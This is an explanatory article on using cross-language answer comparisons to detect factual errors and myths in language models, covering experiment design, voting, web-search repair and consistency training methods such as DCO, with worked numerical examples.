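The misconception results from Ding and colleagues come from GPT-3.5 Turbo and three open Qwen models of the same period, all now far behind current ones. Du and colleagues tested much more recent models, but on business profiles, and not the strongest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A decisive experiment would use current models and measure detection directly, without a repair step:

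1. Collect myths from several language communities, along with ordinary factual questions. Don't select them by whether a model fails them.
2. Record one answer to each question in the user's language, say English. Have people label it right or wrong before running any check.
3. Collect 12 further answers for each check: to the identical English question, to English rewordings, to Chinese versions of those rewordings, and to the English rewordings from a second model. Add a set of English questions made by translating into Chinese and back.
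4. Translate the Chinese answers into English and compare every further answer with the recorded one. Have a bilingual reader inspect a sample of the comparisons.
5. Use separate questions to set each check's threshold, so that all of them flag the same share of right answers, such as 5%.
6. Count the errors that each check catches and the others miss, separately for myths and ordinary facts.

Translating a question into Chinese changes its wording as well as its language, so the questions translated into Chinese and back control for the change in wording. If they expose as many errors as the Chinese questions do, the change in wording explains the result, and the model doesn't need to answer in Chinese.

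The most informative group would be the recorded answers that the model repeats for all 12 English rewordings. Some of these are true and some are false, but English sampling can't distinguish them because the English answers all agree. If the Chinese answers contradict 25% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones, the second language helps find errors that English sampling misses. If they contradict 10% of each, the disagreements don't help identify which answers are false. The results for myths and ordinary facts could easily differ, so a good result on Wikidata questions wouldn't show that the check works for misconceptions.

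The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that among 200 wrong answers, the Chinese check catches 30 that the English rewordings miss, and the rewordings catch 20 that the Chinese check misses. If the two checks were equally good, chance would still produce a difference at least that large about 20% of the time. With 800 wrong answers and the same proportions, 120 against 80, that probability falls below 1%. A model that gets 20% of the questions wrong would need to answer 4,000 questions to produce 800 errors, and one that gets 5% wrong would need to answer 16,000.

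## Deciding what to do with a disagreement

A cross-language check can show that two answers conflict, but someone still has to decide which to believe, if either. Always choosing the answer from the same language doesn't work, as the two questions below show. The answers about the fan are invented, while those about gloriao, a hot Portuguese drink, come from a test in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*.

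| Question | Answer in English | Answer in the local language | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a fan left on overnight kill someone? | No | Yes (Korean) | No |
| What goes into gloriao besides burnt sugar, boiled water and a spirit? | Lemon zest | Coffee (Portuguese) | Coffee |

Trusting English gives the right answer about the fan but the wrong one about the drink, and trusting the local language does the reverse. The other options are to take a majority vote across several languages or to look for evidence outside the model.

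### Trusting one language

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* compares languages by telling a model which language to work in and having it translate its answer back. One of its two datasets has Wikidata facts that Wikipedia covers in every language tested, and the other, ECLeKTic, has facts that appear in Wikipedia in only one language. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

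| Method | Wikidata facts | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 54.6 | 38.4 |
| Work through the question in its own language | 62.1 | 44.6 |
| Work through it in English | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 70.4 | 53.1 |

Going through English raised accuracy over direct answering by 12 points on the Wikidata facts and 9 on ECLeKTic. Considering the fact's origin first raised it by 16 and 15 points. Part of each gain came from writing out the steps, which added 7 and 6 points even when the model stayed in the language of the question. Telling the model to use the language of the Wikipedia page scored 51.0% on ECLeKTic, slightly below letting it choose the language itself.

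One question, in Italian, was where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. Working in English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires, a plausible guess for any Argentine lawyer. When it could choose which language to work in, it chose Spanish because of the jurist's name and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

These gains may not carry over to myths, though this is an inference because neither dataset targets misconceptions. A model may repeat a place's myths most firmly in the language with the most text about that place, as it may with the fan myth in Korean. The local language could still be the better choice for a recent rumour that only local fact-checkers have debunked.

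A user would need to know that the claim is a local misconception before choosing to trust the answer in a language whose speakers don't share it, and that is what they were using the check to find out.

*Cross-Lingual Consensus* (2026) describes a rule that doesn't favour either language in advance. It samples several answers in English and several in the local language, then takes its answer from the language whose answers are more similar to each other. Suppose all ten Korean answers say that a fan can kill, while seven of ten English answers say that it can't and three say that it can. All 45 pairs of Korean answers match but only 24 of the 45 English pairs do, so the rule picks the Korean myth, as it would any myth that the model repeats more consistently in one language than it gives the correct answer in the other.

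### Taking a vote

Voting works well in arithmetic. In *Cross-Lingual Consistency*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B the 250 problems of MGSM in 11 languages. The most common of the 11 answers, one per language, was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the most common of ten English answers, a difference of seven problems. The program that reads the final answer had a much larger effect. In another of their tests, which used a different program, the same model's English vote scored only 71.6%.

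Some of the added languages lowered the vote's accuracy, which peaked at 92.0% with 24 answers and never reached that level again as the total grew to 110. Yu and colleagues then tried every possible set of languages, about 2,000 in all. The best set had six languages and averaged 92.1%, compared with 91.3% for all 11. That difference is about two of the 250 problems, and it could easily be luck, because the best set was chosen using those same problems. It included Bengali, in which the model scored 76.8% when only that language was used, but not French, in which it scored 82.4%, so a weaker language can apparently help if its errors differ from those in the other languages.

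Voting depends on wrong answers being scattered. In the invented example below, the correct answers are 1871 and "months".

| Language | Birth year of an obscure poet | Length of a goldfish's memory |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1871 | A few seconds |
| German | 1874 | A few seconds |
| French | 1871 | A few seconds |
| Spanish | 1869 | A few seconds |
| Japanese | 1880 | Months |
| **Result of the vote** | **1871, with 2 of 5 votes** | **A few seconds, with 4 of 5 votes** |

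The correct year wins with only two votes because the wrong years all differ, but the goldfish myth also wins, and easily, because the answers in four languages repeat it. The Japanese answer contradicted the myth, so the check had worked, but the vote discards that answer and makes the myth look well supported.

A majority vote across languages amplifies whichever answer the model already tends to give in most of them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 70% of the time in each of five languages, independently. The majority is then right 84% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time in each language, the majority is right just 16% of the time. When languages share errors, the answers aren't independent, and both effects are smaller.

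A right answer in the minority is hard to pick out even when no myth is involved. When a model worked through each ECLeKTic question in every language of the dataset, at least one answer was right for 79.3% of the questions. The majority answer was right for 53.4%, and a rule designed to allow minority answers to be chosen was right for only 54.0%.

### Looking for outside evidence

Outside evidence can settle a disagreement even if the model is wrong in every language. Rowen, which Ding and colleagues built, looks for such evidence automatically whenever it flags an answer:

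1. The model turns each rewording of the question into a short search query, keeping the key terms and dropping the rest.
2. The system sends the queries to Google and extracts the most relevant passages from the top pages.
3. The model receives the question, its original reasoning, its first answer and the passages, and writes a new answer.

On TruthfulQA, Ding and colleagues count 6 model calls per question for the version that compares languages and 8 for the version that also uses a second model. These counts presumably treat requests sent together as one call, because checking six rewordings takes 24 requests. The combined version averaged 1.5 searches per question. It ran searches for 23% of the questions, so those questions averaged about six or seven searches each, roughly one per rewording.

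The repair step doesn't always succeed. By the rough estimate given earlier, the combined version flagged 230 of every 1,000 answers, and about 170 of those were wrong. Truthful answers rose from 479 to 593 per 1,000, so the searches corrected 114 more answers than they made wrong. About 56 flagged answers were therefore still wrong after a search.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that Rowen doesn't check whether the evidence it finds is factual. This is a bigger problem for myths than for obscure facts, because a search for the length of a goldfish's memory can return pages that repeat the myth. Someone looking up the answer should prefer a source that addresses both claims and explains why one is wrong. Searching in both languages also helps, since the correction may exist in only one of them.

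Finding evidence is the only one of the four responses that doesn't depend on how many languages the model repeats the myth in. It is also the slowest, so it makes sense to first rule out questions whose correct answer varies by place.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also try to remove disagreements by training a model to give the same answer in every language. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, did this in June 2026 without telling the model which answers were correct. They took 1,000 English arithmetic problems and had the model translate them into ten other languages. It then answered each version 32 times. Each answer earned a reward of

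ln *q*,

where *q* is the share of all the answers, across all the languages, that match it. An answer that makes up 70% of the total earns −0.36 and one that makes up 30% earns −1.20, so training favours the more common answer.

The method raised average accuracy on MGSM by 7.8 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 15.1 for the 7B model and 21.7 for the 14B model. A few scores fell, including the 7B model's in Swahili, from 19.8% to 17.6%, and the 1.5B model's in English, from 52.4% to 50.3%. Before training, the 7B model scored lower in Spanish than the 1.5B model, at 40.2% against 48.8%, so some of the gains may reflect better-formatted answers rather than better arithmetic.

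Elhady and colleagues found that the 7B model's answers also agreed much more often after training, both between languages and within each language. This kind of training could therefore weaken one-language checks as well. The reward suits arithmetic, where the right answer is often the most common one. If most of a model's answers repeat a myth, the same reward would reinforce it.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, proposed a method called *direct consistency optimization*, or DCO, which combines probabilities instead of counting answers. For each possible answer to a question in English and Korean, it trains the model towards

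new English probability ∝ (old English probability) × (old Korean probability)^β,

and does the same for Korean with the languages reversed. A larger β makes the other language pull harder. With β = 1 in both directions, the two languages end up with the same probabilities. The table works this out for two invented starting points, with "yes" as the answer that a fan can kill.

| "Yes" in Korean before | "Yes" in English before | "Yes" in both after |
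|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 7% |
| 99% | 30% | 98% |

The answer from the language in which the model is more confident replaces the answer in the other. In the first row, the English correction replaces the Korean answer. In the second, the Korean myth replaces the English answer, although the model had favoured the truth in English.

Liu and colleagues explain the method's accuracy gains by noting that models are usually less certain when they are wrong. On exam questions, the average entropy of Qwen2.5-14B's answer probabilities was 0.41 when it was right and 0.98 when it was wrong. This pattern may well not hold for popular misconceptions.

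Applying DCO to English and one other language at a time raised accuracy on translated exam questions by up to 8.5 points in the other languages and left English accuracy about the same. The results for Swahili, one of the models' weakest languages, were less favourable and depended on which language had more influence on the other. Agreement, measured by RankC, was 49.4 before training.

| Stronger pull | Agreement after training | Change in English accuracy | Change in Swahili accuracy |
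|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.2 | −4.8 points | +2.3 points |
| Swahili | 59.5 | −11.7 points | +0.2 points |
| English | 56.6 | About zero | +4.2 points |

The setting with the highest agreement also did the most damage to accuracy.

Another method, *CALM* (2025), trains a model on the majority answer across languages, though the paper warns that this answer may be wrong. When Liu and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B with 12 languages, agreement rose by 3.0 points, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points in English and by 5.0 in the other languages. DCO raised all three figures by 7 to 10 points. Liu and colleagues also caution that enforcing agreement too strictly could erase legitimate differences between cultures.

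### Steering the answers without retraining

A July 2026 paper, *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, describes changes applied to Gemma 3 12B while it is running, intended to make it answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. Many of the questions, such as those about the citizenship of someone who holds two passports, have more than one valid answer.

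One method, *activation steering*, starts with pairs of answers, one that the model prefers in English and one that it prefers in another language, such as Bulgarian. The researcher runs the model on both answers, subtracts its internal state for the English choice from its state for the Bulgarian one, and averages the differences across pairs. The researcher then adds this average to the model's internal state at one layer whenever it answers in English.

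A simpler method is to tell the model to answer as a typical person born, raised and living in Bulgaria. The table compares the two methods by the Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's English answers and its answers in the other language. A distance of 0 means the two distributions of answers are identical.

| Language | No change | Activation steering | Persona instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
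| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.490 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.436 | 0.396 |
| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Both methods brought the answers closer together, and the persona instruction had less effect on ordinary facts that needed no correction. In one setting, steering towards Bulgarian made the results worse on 182 ordinary facts and better on 36. These results mainly concern how well the answers match those in the target language, so they don't show that either method makes a model more accurate.

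The persona instruction would be a poor way to resolve a disagreement about a myth. It tells the model to rely on what a typical person from the country would consider correct, so a model with a Korean persona could follow it by warning that sleeping with a fan on is dangerous.

### Whether agreement still counts as evidence

Agreement between languages is evidence because the answers could have differed. If training has pushed a model to give matching answers, they may match whether they are right or wrong, so a match should be weaker evidence. The table uses the earlier example of 100 English answers, 20 of them wrong, and adds two invented outcomes of such training.

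| | Before training | After training, same accuracy | After training, half the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong English answers | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong answers repeated in the second language | 8 | 18 | 9 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 9.5% | 18.6% | 9.2% |

If accuracy stays the same, 18.6% of the matching answers are wrong, only slightly below the 20% for all answers. If training also halves the errors, a matching answer is as reliable as before, but the check adds almost nothing, because only 10% of all answers are wrong to begin with.

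Real training has had milder effects. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, June 2026) compared several training methods on multiple-choice facts in 12 languages. It counted how often a model gave the right answer, or the same wrong answer, in all 12. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model and training | Same right answer in all 12 | Same wrong answer in all 12 | Share of full agreement that was right |
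|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, before | 1.7% | 1.5% | 53% |
| OLMo 2 7B, DCO | 6.4% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 5.3% | 1.7% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, DCO | 11.8% | 3.0% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained on correct answers | 8.7% | 1.5% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rewarded for correct answers | 7.7% | 1.7% | 82% |

DCO nearly tripled OLMo 2's shared errors, but full agreement on right answers grew even faster, so agreement became a slightly better sign that an answer was right. Training therefore doesn't always weaken agreement as evidence, although it can still cause the check to miss more errors.

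The source of the training signal seems to matter. The last two methods in the table used known correct answers, and they increased agreement on right answers without increasing it on wrong ones. The last one also gave a bonus when the model was right in all 12 languages. It raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.4 points on questions without answer options, while DCO lowered it by 0.6 points.

Von Rad and colleagues warn that better recall across languages may also spread incorrect associations more consistently. Their questions are about ordinary facts. The effect could be worse for misconceptions, especially with methods that learn only from a model's own answers.

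A developer who plans this kind of training should run the cross-language check first and look up the disagreements, because training may remove many of them without correcting the errors. Users who don't know how a model was trained can ask it about myths with known answers and count how often its wrong answers match across languages. If nearly all match, searching the web or asking a different model is likely to reveal more than asking in another language.
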